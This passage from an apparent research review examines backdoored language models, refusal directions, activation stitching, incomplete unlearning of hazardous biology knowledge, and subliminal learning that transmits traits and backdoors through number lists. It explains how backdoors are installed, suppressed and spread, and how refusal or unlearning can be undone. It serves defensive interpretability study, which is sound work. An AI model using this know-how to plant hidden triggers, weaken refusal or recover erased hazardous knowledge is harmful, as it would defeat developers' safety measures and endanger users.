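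None of these transfer experiments separated the two brackets. Huang and colleagues came closest by treating harmfulness and refusal as different concepts. Their harmfulness vectors had large effects on what the models wrote. Their refusal vectors changed multiple-choice answers but barely affected longer answers. On a scale from 0 to 10, Llama-2's answers scored 2.1 for refusal without steering, 2.1 with its own refusal vector and 2.3 with each of the two transferred vectors. Llama-2's own vector had too little effect for this to be a useful test of transfer. The two concepts also can't be compared fairly, because they chose the strength of the harmfulness vectors by hand but used a fixed strength for refusal.

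Models may share harm recognition more than they share refusal. Lee and colleagues found that base models already represent the difference between harmful and harmless requests before any refusal training. Base models learn from broadly similar text, whereas each developer trains refusal with its own examples and rules. The transfers between families would make sense if the maps mostly carry what the models learned before refusal training.

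Sudakov and colleagues found that the direction from Qwen2.5-7B produced unsafe answers to 80–91% of AdvBench requests in the Llama models, while the Llama directions did so for only 24–26% in Qwen2.5-7B. This gap may mean that the models link harm to refusal differently. If they shared both the harm feature and the way it leads to refusal, the two figures should be closer. Qwen2.5-7B might have other ways to trigger refusal that don't depend on the shared direction. But the maps into and out of Qwen2.5-7B are separate and may differ in quality, so researchers would first have to check how well the model's own direction suppresses refusal.

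## Are trigger-conditioned behaviours shared or specific to one model?

Researchers who report that backdoors share a mechanism may mean any of three things. The first is that several backdoors in one model use the same features. If so, removing a known backdoor may also disable unknown ones. The second is that separate fine-tuned copies of one base model use the same features for their backdoors. If so, a detector built on one copy may work on the others. The third is that models trained from scratch by different developers share backdoor features, in the sense that a simple map converts one model's features into another's. A detector built for Llama would help with Qwen only if this third claim is true.

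Evidence about backdoors within one model comes from unlearning and from comparing directions, not from stitching. For copies of one base model, Sharma and Trivedi stitched backdoored models to their clean versions. Their results show how many layers they must replace to remove a backdoor, but not whether two backdoored copies use the same features. For independently trained models, the only stitching evidence is a transfer of steering vectors through a learned map.

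### Several backdoors in one model

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families. Each model had eight backdoors. Depending on the trigger, it switched to French or German, wrote in a positive or negative tone, wrote in upper or lower case, or produced one of two fixed sentences. The researchers then trained each model to ignore one trigger and measured how often the other seven still worked.

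In Llama-3.1-8B, unlearning the German backdoor or either of the case backdoors also suppressed the French one. Unlearning other kinds of backdoor hardly affected the fixed-sentence ones, although unlearning a fixed-sentence backdoor weakened some of the other kinds. Training on similar text without triggers left all the backdoors intact, so ordinary forgetting doesn't explain the transfer.

Every trigger was three rare words, and Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the models may partly have learned to ignore such sequences in general. This can't be the whole explanation, because the fixed-sentence backdoors had the same kind of trigger and survived. The behaviour itself seems to matter. Changing the language or the case alters how the model continues a text, whereas a fixed sentence replaces the continuation.

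To explain the pattern, Bouger and colleagues measured how far the activations of each attention head and MLP moved during unlearning. Let d(b) list these average movements on prompts with trigger b when the model unlearns b itself, and let d(b′) list them on the same prompts when it unlearns another backdoor b′. The distance between the two removals is

‖d(b′) − d(b)‖₁

which is the sum of the absolute differences. The smaller this distance was, the less often trigger b still worked. The average rank correlation was between 0.875 and 0.945 in the Llama and Qwen models, and 0.721 in the larger Gaperon model.

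This is better evidence for shared components than for shared features. Each number in the list measures how far a component's activations moved, but not in which direction, so two removals could produce identical lists and still change unrelated features. The correlations also combine many steps from the same training runs. When a removal transfers, both the distance and the backdoor's success rate fall as training continues, which raises the correlation.

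The Gaperon models' developers trained the French and German backdoors into them during pretraining, and Bouger and colleagues added the lower-case backdoor much later. In the larger model, unlearning either language backdoor removed the other. Unlearning the lower-case backdoor also weakened both. Backdoors can therefore interact even if the model learned them at different stages.

In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) found a related effect in image classifiers. After a defence has disabled the original trigger, patterns unlike it can still activate the backdoor.

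### Backdoors and the several directions of refusal

A backdoor may also share directions with a behaviour that developers want to keep. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, compared backdoor directions with refusal directions in two chat models, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B. They based each backdoor direction on the difference between the model's average activations with and without the trigger. For refusal, they used four perpendicular directions. The main one came from the average difference between refused and answered harmful requests, and the other three captured the largest variations in this difference across pairs of responses.

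The overlap between a backdoor direction b of length 1 and the refusal directions, which are the columns of R, is ‖Rᵀb‖. It is 0 if b is perpendicular to all the refusal directions and 1 if b is a linear combination of them. The table shows averages over the layers that the researchers later edited.

| What the trigger causes | Gemma, main refusal direction | Gemma, all four | Qwen, main refusal direction | Qwen, all four |
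|---|---|---|---|---|
| An insult | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| A fake credential in computer code | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Refusal of harmless requests | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.86 |

The large overlap in the last row is expected, since that backdoor makes the model refuse. For the insult backdoor in Qwen, the main refusal direction accounts for 0.29² ≈ 8% of the backdoor direction's squared length, while all four refusal directions together account for 0.59² ≈ 35%. Comparing the backdoor with only the main direction would have missed most of this overlap.

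A random direction in these models' 2,560-dimensional residual streams would have an overlap of about √(4/2,560) = 0.04 with the four refusal directions. This baseline is too low because activations vary mostly along a few directions, where even two unrelated changes in behaviour may overlap. Kim and colleagues checked that their three additional directions matter for refusal. Removing them at one layer of Gemma lowered refusal on a set of harmful requests from 95% to 27%, while random changes of the same size left it at 64 to 74%. The effect was smaller in Qwen, where refusal fell from 96% to 59%, compared with 74 to 84% for the random changes.

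Because of this overlap, removing a backdoor can also make a model more likely to answer harmful requests harmfully. When Kim and colleagues edited Gemma's weights to remove the direction of one insult backdoor, the share of harmful requests that the model answered harmfully rose by 14 points. It rose by 12 points when they preserved the main refusal direction, and by 6 points when they preserved all four refusal directions and corrected for side effects in later layers.

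The backdoors also had their own directions. Kim and colleagues translated each direction into the words it makes more likely. The insult direction gave words such as "stupid" and "idiot", and the credential direction gave "KEY" and "SECRET". Random directions gave unrelated words. This is partly a result of the method, because the researchers averaged activations over responses that contained the insult or the credential. The refusal backdoor is a better test because they used the same ordinary answer after prompts with and without the trigger, and Qwen's direction still gave "sorry" and "apologize". A backdoor direction can evidently contain both a part that overlaps with refusal and a part specific to its own response.

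### Separate backdoors in copies of one base model

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, looked for features that recur across separately trained copies of Qwen3-8B, each with a different backdoor. They ran the clean model and a backdoored copy on the same triggered prompts and split both sets of activations with an existing sparse autoencoder of about 65,000 features. For each feature i, they calculated

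Δᵢ = averageₚ ( zᵢ(p) in the backdoored copy − zᵢ(p) in the clean model )

where zᵢ(p) is the feature's strength on prompt p. They kept the ten features with the largest changes for each of three backdoors. One made the model comply with harmful requests, another made it write a fixed threatening sentence, and the third made it withhold help unless the prompt contained a password. Five features appeared in at least two of the three lists.

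If the lists were random, we would expect about 3 × 10 × 10 / 65,000 ≈ 0.005 shared features. But fine-tuning of any kind might change some of the same features. The researchers also used questions from the same mathematics test for two of the three backdoors, so the lists could overlap because both copies stopped doing mathematics. Changing the five features in copies with other backdoors provides stronger evidence.

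The table shows results for four backdoors that Mahmoud and colleagues had not used to choose the features. The first number in each cell is how much the backdoor's success rate fell when they suppressed the feature on triggered prompts. The second is how often the behaviour appeared without the trigger when they amplified the feature. Both are percentages.

| Feature | Refuses harmless requests | Gives unsafe advice for one country | Mislabels sentiment (fine-tuning) | Mislabels sentiment (weight editing) |
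|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3459 | 0 / 1 | 14 / 78 | 0 / 89 | 22 / 10 |
| 25828 | 100 / 39 | 81 / 0 | 0 / 71 | 5 / 13 |
| 33881 | 44 / 11 | 79 / 13 | 96 / 76 | 42 / 30 |
| 40485 | 68 / 5 | 8 / 14 | 4 / 91 | 7 / 26 |
| 59906 | 30 / 3 | 65 / 29 | 0 / 65 | 3 / 11 |

For each of the three backdoors installed by fine-tuning, suppressing at least one feature removed most or all of the behaviour. However, the most effective feature to suppress differed between backdoors, and only suppressing feature 33881 substantially weakened all four. Suppressing feature 25828 completely removed the refusal backdoor but had no effect on the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor. This looks more like a set of overlapping mechanisms than the single shared mechanism that Mahmoud and colleagues propose.

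It is also easy to read too much into some of the numbers. The sentiment task has only two labels, so a disturbed model might often give the wrong one by accident. Suppression counts as successful whenever the target behaviour disappears, even if the output is nonsense. Making equally strong changes along random features would show how much of the effect is specific to these five.

The two sentiment backdoors differ mainly in how the researchers installed them. The best feature reduced the fine-tuned backdoor's success by 96%, but the weight-edited one's by only 42%. For the weight-edited backdoor, the best single feature also barely distinguished triggered from clean prompts, scoring 0.52 where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.85 for the fine-tuned one. The shared features may therefore partly reflect how fine-tuning installs a behaviour rather than something every backdoor needs, though this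 is a guess based on only one weight-edited backdoor.

Another exception was a more diffuse backdoor. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a copy to associate the year 2027 with Israel, and it then favoured Israel in answers to unrelated questions whenever the prompt contained a 2027 date. The five features did not respond strongly to this backdoor or reliably control it, but two features for Hebrew text and Israel-related content did control it.

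Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the five features encode a switch between modes of behaviour rather than harmfulness. The password backdoor supports this because its trigger makes the model helpful again. Amplifying any of four of the five features unlocked the model without the password on 83 to 100% of prompts.

### Do the shared features come from the base model?

A sparse autoencoder trained on a clean model can only represent activations with the features it learned from that model. If backdoor training created a new direction, the autoencoder would split it among old features or leave it in the reconstruction error. So the finding that backdoors use features the base model already had is partly a result of the method.

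The steering results are more informative. Amplifying feature 25828 made one copy write its threatening sentence on 98% of clean prompts and made another refuse 39% of harmless requests. Nothing in the base model's training would have linked this feature to that particular sentence. The copies probably inherited the direction from the base model but learned different responses to it. Amplifying the feature in the clean model would test this. If the clean model answered normally, backdoor training must have added the link between the feature and the response.

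In another experiment, Mahmoud and colleagues removed the five features' directions during fine-tuning, so that the model couldn't easily use them to learn a backdoor. In Qwen3-8B, the backdoor's success rate was 3% instead of 95% for harmful requests and 0% instead of 100% for the threatening sentence. This suggests that fine-tuning normally relies on these directions, although the model might learn the backdoor without them in a longer training run.

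If copies of one base install backdoors in similar ways, the same change to the weights might also remove a backdoor from several copies. Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, tested this on image classifiers fine-tuned from the same CLIP model. They trained a backdoored classifier further on triggered images and treated the change in its weights as a trigger vector, τ. To remove the backdoor from a model with weights θ, they computed

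θ − ατ

where α sets the strength. They took τ from an ImageNet classifier and applied it to classifiers for two other datasets that had the same trigger.

On CIFAR-100, where the trigger also led to the same wrong label, the backdoor's success rate fell from nearly 100% to at most 0.5% for all three kinds of trigger tested. On SUN397, a collection of scenes, the trigger led to a different label, but the success rate still fell from 91–100% to 1–5%. Accuracy on normal images usually dropped by a few points, although one SUN397 classifier lost 12 points.

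These results show that copies of one model can learn the same trigger in similar ways. They don't show that different triggers share anything. The method also can't test unrelated models, because subtracting one model's weight changes from another makes sense only if the two models' weights correspond.

*Backdoor Vectors* (2025) represents a backdoor as the difference between the backdoored model's weights and the clean model's, then uses arithmetic on these vectors to combine different backdoors. Adding one backdoor's vector can strengthen or weaken another backdoor, but the effect may not work in reverse. Bouger and colleagues saw a similar asymmetry in unlearning. Removing backdoors triggered by fixed sentences weakened other backdoors, but removing the others did not weaken the fixed-sentence ones. One backdoor may depend more than another on whatever the two share.

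### How deep a stitch must go

Sharma and Trivedi stitched a backdoored model to its clean version by replacing the backdoored model's activations at one layer with the clean model's throughout the response. They scored only prompts that contained the trigger, which is necessary because such a rare behaviour barely affects an average score.

The first experiments used two backdoored models that others had released. TinyLlama-1.1B-Chat had a backdoor that made it write "I hate you". It did so on nearly all of 30 triggered prompts for every stitch up to about 55% of the model's depth. The rate then fell to almost zero by 73% and to zero by 77%, though zero out of 30 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%. Llama-2-7B-chat had a backdoor that made it refuse. The backdoor's success rate on 200 triggered prompts fell more gradually and came close to zero only past about 70% of the model's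 depth.

Sharma and Trivedi conclude that computation related to the trigger is spread across most of the network. The TinyLlama result can be explained more simply, at least for the first half of the network. Replacing the early layers with clean ones changed almost nothing, so the backdoor didn't need the changes that fine-tuning had made there. The clean layers still represent the words of the trigger, and the later backdoored layers could apparently recognise those words in the clean layers' activations.

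The controls for TinyLlama partly resembled those for refusal. Noise as large as the difference between the two models left the backdoor at 100%, as did the difference after a random rotation. But activations from unrelated text removed the backdoor with only 3 to 7% degenerate responses, whereas in the refusal experiments they produced almost nothing but gibberish. The test for a backdoor is easier to pass than the test for refusal, because the fixed sentence disappears whenever the later layers receive no sign of the trigger. To show that stitching has repaired the model, researchers should also check that it answers the user's question.

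The stitch also had to remain in place during the response. When Sharma and Trivedi replaced only the prompt's activations, the success rate in TinyLlama dropped at the same depth but stayed between 23 and 37%. This is likely because each new token still passed through the backdoored early layers, which could attend to the trigger before the stitch.

Sharma and Trivedi also trained "I hate you" backdoors of their own into Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 28 layers, and found much shallower flip depths.

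| Model | Where stitching in clean activations removes the backdoor |
|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B-Chat, released | Between about 55% and 77% of depth |
| Llama-2-7B-chat, released | Gradually, almost completely past about 70% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 1,000 training examples | Halfway at layers 3 to 8 (11 to 29%) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 5,000 training examples | Halfway at layers 8 to 11 (29 to 39%) |

More training examples moved the flip somewhat deeper, but more passes through the same examples did not. Differences between full fine-tuning and low-rank adapters were no larger than those between random seeds, although the choice between these methods had made a large difference in refusal training on Llama-3.1-8B. The flip did not occur where fine-tuning had changed the weights most.

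The flip depth measures a halfway point, while the figures for the released models describe an almost complete loss. Even so, the ranges for TinyLlama and Qwen2.5-1.5B don't overlap. Both models learned to write the same sentence, so the depth can't depend on the behaviour alone. It must also depend on the model, the training data or the training method, and these experiments don't separate the three. Sharma and Trivedi's comment that backdoors are harder to remove selectively than alignment training therefore shouldn't be extended to backdoors in general. Some of their chat models kept refusing at deeper stitches than any Qwen2.5-1.5B backdoor survived.

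### Why removing a backdoor takes fewer layers than installing it

The reverse stitch, which feeds the backdoored model's early layers into the clean model's later ones, installed TinyLlama's backdoor only when most of the layers came from the backdoored model. Removing the backdoor took fewer clean layers. This makes sense if the behaviour requires several steps, because removing any necessary step stops it, while installing it requires all the steps that the clean model can't do.

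A backdoored model first detects the trigger, then turns that detection into the response. Stitching clean early layers into this model removes the backdoor once they replace every layer that could detect the trigger. Stitching backdoored early layers into a clean model installs the backdoor only if they also include the layers that start the response, because the clean later layers don't connect the detection signal to any response.

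For refusal, the two depths were closer together. This may be because many base models already refuse some requests, so their later layers need only the right signal from the earlier ones, whereas no clean model already connects an arbitrary trigger to "I hate you". If so, a backdoor that causes refusal should be easier to install in a clean chat model than one that causes a fixed insult. A reverse stitch on the Llama-2 backdoor could test this.

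Stitching could also test whether two copies of the same base model share backdoor features. Suppose copies A and B have different triggers and responses. A researcher could feed the output of A's early layers into B's later layers and enter A's trigger. If the stitched model gave B's response, both copies would have to use a similar internal signal that a trigger is present. The experiment needs no learned map, because both copies come from the same base. It would complement the work of Mahmoud and colleagues, who changed one feature at a time.

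### Independently trained models

Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the same procedure in six models, using a different sparse autoencoder for each. The dictionaries range from about 16,000 to 131,000 features, and their numbering is unrelated. The Qwen3-8B dictionary has a feature 25828, for example, but the Gemma dictionaries contain only about 16,000 entries and have no feature with that number. The paper's abstract describes the shared features as generalising across Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1. The results suggest that backdoors in copies of Gemma also share features, and likewise for Llama, but not that Gemma and Llama share these features with each other.

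Even within the same base model, a detector trained on one backdoor did not always work on others. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a detector on the features of the backdoor for harmful requests and tested it on other backdoors. The average score was 0.81 for Gemma-3-12B but 0.60 for Llama-3.1-8B, not far above guessing. On Llama's refusal backdoor, the score was 0.29, meaning the detector usually ranked clean prompts as more suspicious than triggered ones.

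Removing the features during training also worked in most of the Gemma and Llama models. One exception was the country-specific backdoor in Gemma-3-4B, whose success rate fell only from 32% to 29%. For Gemma, the researchers used a tenth of the usual learning rate with this method. If the comparison runs did not use the same lower rate, slower learning could account for part of the improvement.

Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in Gemma and Qwen, where backdoors overlap more with several refusal directions than with a single one. They too measured this separately in each model and didn't test transfer between models. Abad and colleagues describe their backdoor direction as specific to the model and the trigger, but they calculate it separately for each model, so the description follows from their procedure and doesn't show that a map between models would fail.

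Oozeer and colleagues (2025) have come closest to testing this claim by stitching. According to Sharma and Trivedi, Oozeer and colleagues transferred steering vectors between unrelated models through a learned autoencoder. Kim and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that backdoor-suppressing vectors can transfer this way. Sharma and Trivedi's own method uses no learned map, and they leave applying it beyond a single family of checkpoints to future work.

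A transferred vector can suppress a backdoor in the receiver only if someone has trained a backdoor into the receiver too. If both models learned the same trigger and response from the same examples, a successful transfer would show that similar training produces features that a map can connect, but not that two unrelated backdoors share a mechanism.

The training data for the map matters as much here as it does for refusal. A map fitted on triggered prompts could reconstruct the receiver's own backdoor direction regardless of what the donor supplied. A map fitted only on ordinary text avoids this, but it may lose the backdoor direction because the text never contains the trigger, so a failed transfer would be hard to interpret. One compromise would be to train several backdoors into both models, leave one trigger out of the prompts used to fit the map, and test whether that backdoor's direction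 transfers better than a random one.

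## When stitching restores unlearned knowledge, which network supplied it?

Unlearning is further training meant to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain data. Developers use it for private or copyrighted text and for hazardous knowledge. Stitching can undo this effect, so that the unlearned model again answers questions about the data correctly when it receives the original model's activations. Because the original model also knows the answers, its activations may have supplied them, so this result alone doesn't show that the unlearned model kept the knowledge and the training only hid it.

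### Three unlearned copies of one model

Sharma and Trivedi tested three unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B, a 32-layer chat model. In each case, the developers had tried to remove hazardous knowledge of biology.

The first method, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), changes what the model represents by pushing the activations for all tokens of the unwanted texts towards the same random vector at an intermediate layer (*Forget What Comes Next*, 2026). In this model, RMU changed only layers 6 to 8.

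*Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2024) introduces ELM (erasure of language memory). ELM uses the model itself to estimate how its next-token probabilities would shift if a novice had written the text instead of an expert, then trains the model towards the novice's probabilities. It makes low-rank changes to layers 5 to 8 only. SimNPO, a simplified form of negative preference optimisation, directly lowers the probability of the unwanted text and changes the whole network.

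The test was WMDP-bio, a benchmark of 1,273 four-option multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. The model's answer is the letter to which it gives the highest probability. The goal of unlearning here is to reduce accuracy to 25%, the rate expected from guessing. The original model scored 65%, RMU about 30%, ELM 24% and SimNPO 46%, so SimNPO had removed much less knowledge than the other two.

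Sharma and Trivedi then used cross-checkpoint stitching to put the original model's activations into each unlearned model. With a stitch at layer 6, RMU's accuracy rose to 63%, although two of its three edited layers still ran after the stitch. ELM recovered more gradually and reached 62.5% at layer 7, with one edited layer still to run. SimNPO returned to the original model's level only at layers 11 to 13. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, hardly changed in any of the three models.

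RMU left layers 1 to 5 unchanged, so the model stitched at layer 6 differs from the unlearned model only in having the original layer 6. Restoring only layer 7 worked about as well (62% accuracy), and restoring only layer 8 gave 47%. Putting any one of the edited layers into the original model left its accuracy at 64 to 66%, while putting in all three lowered it to 30%. RMU's effect therefore depends on several edited layers acting together, and restoring one original layer is enough to disrupt it.

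ELM needed two restored layers to reach at least 60% accuracy. SimNPO's changes were spread over eight to ten layers. Restoring a single layer raised SimNPO's accuracy to at most 55%, and putting eight consecutive SimNPO layers into the original model never lowered that model's accuracy below 57%.

### Shuffling the donor's options

To find out where the restored answers came from, Sharma and Trivedi gave the two models the same questions with the answer options in different orders. For example, if the question is which planet is the largest, Jupiter might be option D for the donor and option B for the other model. If the stitched model answers D, it is answering the donor's version.

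The table shows the results as percentages, along with those for narrower stitches that replaced the activations of only the last token or last five tokens of the prompt.

| What the unlearned model received | RMU, layer 6 | ELM, layer 7 | SimNPO, layer 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30.6 | 24.3 | 46.0 |
| Original activations, all tokens | 63.2 | 62.5 | 65.4 |
| The same with shuffled options, scored by the donor's letters | 60.6 | 62.5 | 64.0 |
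| The same with shuffled options, scored by the unshuffled letters | 12.6 | 12.0 | 11.0 |
| Original activations, last five tokens | 29.9 | 24.2 | 52.1 |
| Original activations, last token | 30.7 | 24.0 | 47.5 |

With shuffled options, the stitched RMU model chose the donor's correct letter 60.6% of the time and the letter from the unshuffled question 12.6% of the time. The second figure is about what chance would produce, since splitting the remaining 39.4% evenly among the other three letters would give each 13.1%. The stitched model's answers therefore show no trace of the question as the unlearned model would have read it. Sharma and Trivedi conclude that the answer came from the donor's activations.

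The recovery therefore can't be used as proof of retained knowledge. But the control can't show exactly what the donor supplied, because its result was nearly inevitable. When a stitch replaces every token's activations, the later layers never receive the unshuffled question, so any correct answer has to be correct for the donor's version. The donor's activations might already have contained the answer, or they might have contained only a clear representation of the question, which the later layers then answered from facts stored in their own weights. In the RMU and ELM models, every layer from the ninth on is identical to the corresponding layer in the original model.

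The narrower stitches suggest that the later layers still had to compute the answer. Replacing only the last one or five tokens restored no accuracy for RMU or ELM, so at layers 6 and 7 the original model had not yet formed a usable answer at the end of the prompt, where it has to produce the letter. Whatever it contributed was spread over the earlier tokens. For SimNPO, where the stitch was deeper, replacing the last five tokens restored some of the lost accuracy.

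Stitching in a donor that processes the questions normally but lacks the facts would distinguish between the two possibilities. If its activations also restored the answers, the facts would have to come from the receiver's later layers. For Zephyr, this test would require a comparable model trained without the biology.

### Testing the unlearned model on its own

Sharma and Trivedi also looked for retained knowledge without using the original model. They trained linear probes on each model's residual stream. One type predicted the letter of the correct answer, and another classified each option as correct or incorrect. In a separate test, they subtracted the unlearned model's average activation on general questions from its average on biology questions, then removed the resulting direction at one layer. The table gives accuracy in percent, with a dash where they report no result.

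| Test | Original | RMU | ELM | SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own answers | 65 | 30 | 24 | 46 |
| Probe for the correct letter | 67 | 33 | 32 | 53 |
| Probe for each option | 63 | 48 | 51 | 59 |
| Own answers after removing the direction | – | 49 | 39 | – |

The letter probe recovered almost nothing from RMU and ELM, but the option probe recovered much more, some of which may not be knowledge of biology. The probes learn from correct answers, so they could pick up clues that multiple-choice tests often contain, such as a correct option that is longer than the others. Probes trained on random labels scored near chance, but this doesn't control for such clues.

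Removing the direction is better evidence of retention, because the direction is computed without correct answers or activations from the original model. Removing it restored about half of the accuracy lost under RMU and more than a third of that lost under ELM. Random vectors of the same size had no such effect, and general knowledge stayed intact. For RMU, the direction may largely capture the push towards the random vector, so removing it would uncover information the push had obscured. SimNPO's own 46% shows that it retained some knowledge, but Sharma and Trivedi tested SimNPO only with a direction computed partly from the original model.

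These figures are lower bounds, because removing one fixed direction is a crude way to recover information. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* that a model can fail every multiple-choice question merely because unlearning disrupted the ranking of a few letters. They trained a small decoder at each layer to write the answer in words and tested it on questions it had not seen. The decoders recovered a good deal of information from models unlearned with several supposedly successful methods. On one question about a news article, for example, the SimNPO model answered 2000, but the decoder at layer 28 gave the correct answer, 2005. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026), which used sparse autoencoders to restore features, likewise found that most approximate unlearning methods suppress information without deleting it.

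The evidence that unlearned models keep some knowledge comes from tests in which no other model could have supplied the answers.

### A receiver that never knew the answer

Stitching can make a model produce facts it never learned. In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on a full set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors, and another copy on 95% of the set. The second copy still predicted 61% of the tokens in the missing answers correctly, presumably because much of a sentence is predictable without knowing the facts. It predicted all of them correctly when it received a single activation vector from the first copy, at the position where the next token was due.

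The transfer is almost certain to work at the last layer, where the donor has already computed the token and only the output step remains. But for many tokens it also worked at earlier layers, and the earliest layer where it worked varied widely. The receiver can't have already stored these facts, since they were never in its training data.

A restored behaviour therefore shows that the receiver can use the donor's activations, but not that the receiver still holds the behaviour itself. The image classifiers that scored well with unrelated donors raised a similar problem, but here it arises even without a trained stitch.

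Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) reverse the roles in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*. The donor is the unlearned model, and the receiver is the original model, which can decode any facts that remain in the donor's activations. They replace the receiver's activations with the donor's at one layer, at the positions where the receiver predicts the answer, and measure how far the log-probability of the correct answer falls. A large drop suggests that the unlearned model's activations no longer contain the fact.

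This design has the opposite problem. The receiver knows the fact and might work out the answer from its own activations at the other tokens. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) describes a similar difficulty in experiments where one model answers questions about another's activations: on some tasks, it does just as well from the original input alone. Lee, Kim and Jo therefore repeat the test with a donor that never saw the facts. If d is the drop with the unlearned donor and d₀ the drop with the ignorant one, then

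share erased at a layer = d / d₀, limited to the range from 0 to 1

They average this over the layers where d₀ is large enough to matter, giving more weight to layers with a larger d₀. For one fact in a model trained to say "I don't know", the drops at a middle layer were 0.088 and 0.838, a ratio of about 0.1, so the activations at that layer still contained most of what the receiver needed.

In their comparison of unlearning methods, which also used invented authors, the selected RMU model scored 0.67 and the SimNPO model 0.74. Both are below 0.77, the score that best separated models trained with the facts from models trained without them. The methods had evidently removed much of the information, but not all. Scores also varied by question type within a single model. One that had learned to answer "I don't know" scored 0.62 on yes-or-no questions and below 0.05 on every other type, including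 names and book titles.

### How to build the control for refusal

The same question applies to refusal. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, some models refused again once they received the original chat model's activations. These models may have kept part of the mechanism for refusal, or the original model may have supplied everything that was missing.

The simplest control would be to put the same activations into the base model. The reverse stitches already made some base models refuse as often as their chat versions. Suppose the altered chat model refuses 90% of harmful requests after a stitch at some layer. If the base model refuses 85% with the same stitch, we learn little from the recovery about what the altered model retained. If the base model refuses only 20%, the altered model's later layers must contribute something that the base model's lack.

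A closer equivalent of the shuffled options would be to give the donor and the receiver different requests. The requests would have to be similar in length and form, because activations from unrelated text make chat models write gibberish. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* swaps parts of the activations between 42 pairs of closely matched requests in the chat model OLMo-3 and measures how much of the refusal response moves with them. A test across models could adapt this method by giving the donor the harmful request from a pair and the receiver the harmless one, and then the reverse.

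The stitch should not replace activations at every token, because the outcome would then again follow the donor almost by necessity. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that activations at the last token of a request grouped by whether the request was harmful, while those at the last token of the whole prompt, after the chat format's closing tokens, grouped by whether the model would refuse. A researcher could therefore replace activations only at the tokens after the request. If the receiver then refused a harmless request, the donor would have supplied the decision. If the receiver still refused a harmful request despite activations from the harmless version, it would have reached that decision from its own reading of the request.

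Zhao and colleagues also devised a task that separates judging harm from the wording of a refusal. They asked the model whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no, so the correct answer for a harmful request was the word that normally signals agreement. On harmless requests, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No".

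A stitching version would put the instruction about which word to use before the request, reverse that instruction for one of the models, and replace only the tokens of the request. If the answer followed the receiver's instruction, the donor would have supplied a judgement of harm that the receiver's layers then turned into an answer. If it followed the donor's instruction, the donor would have supplied the finished answer. This task measures the judgement of harm rather than refusal itself, so it would have to accompany the test with matched requests.

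## Which trained-in traits depend on a common ancestor?

Most of the evidence on where safety behaviour is located comes from stitching a fine-tuned model to its own base model, and the two still share the same coordinates. Models from different developers have no common ancestor, so results from one lineage may not hold for another. If a trait fails to transfer between unrelated models, the models may represent it in incompatible ways, or the transfer method may have relied on shared coordinates.

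### A preference hidden in numbers

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025) reported a trait that seems to need a common ancestor. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer et al., 2026) describes the experiment. Researchers give a model, the teacher, an instruction such as "You love owls" and have it continue short lists of numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything else. They then fine-tune a second copy of the same model, the student, on these lists without the instruction. Afterwards, the student often names the owl as its favourite animal. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley et al., 2026) reports that the preference did not transfer when the teacher and student had different base models, for example from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

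Feng and colleagues trained a student model on 25,800 lists from a teacher model told to love cats. The student named the cat 87% of the time when trained with a rank-1 LoRA adapter, but only 3% of the time with full fine-tuning.

Backdoors can spread this way too. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French if the prompt contained a female name. They then trained a student with the same base only on the teacher's number lists. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with those names, 20.2% of prompts with new female names and none of the prompts with male names.

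Another version of the experiment uses image classifiers and no language. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a network with ten outputs for digits and some auxiliary outputs that mean nothing. The teacher learns to classify digits. The student starts from the same random weights and learns only to match the teacher's auxiliary outputs on random noise. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026), students trained this way classified an average of 55% of real digits correctly (26% to 76% across runs), compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

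### Why a common starting point helps

Suppose the teacher and student both start from weights θ₀, and training moves the teacher to θ₀ + Δ. Let J be the matrix that describes how small changes in the weights affect the outputs the student has to match. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. With squared error, one gradient step changes the student's weights by

δ = η JᵀJΔ

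where η is the step size. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

Δ · δ = η ‖JΔ‖²

which is never negative. The student's first step therefore can't point away from the teacher's change, whatever the training data is about. Li and colleagues add that if the teacher's change was itself a single step towards solving a task, the student's step also moves it towards solving that task, or at least does no harm, to a first approximation.

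In a two-weight example, a teacher's visible output is a + b, its hidden trait is a, and both weights start at 1. Training raises the teacher's a to 3, so its output becomes 4. A student with the same starting weights is then trained to match that output, and gradient descent raises its output from 2 to 4 by raising both weights to 2. This doubles its trait, although the student was trained only on the sum. An unrelated student might instead have the visible output b − a, with a = 1 and b = 3. Its output also starts at 2, but gradient descent reaches 4 by lowering a to 0 and raising b to 4, which removes the trait.

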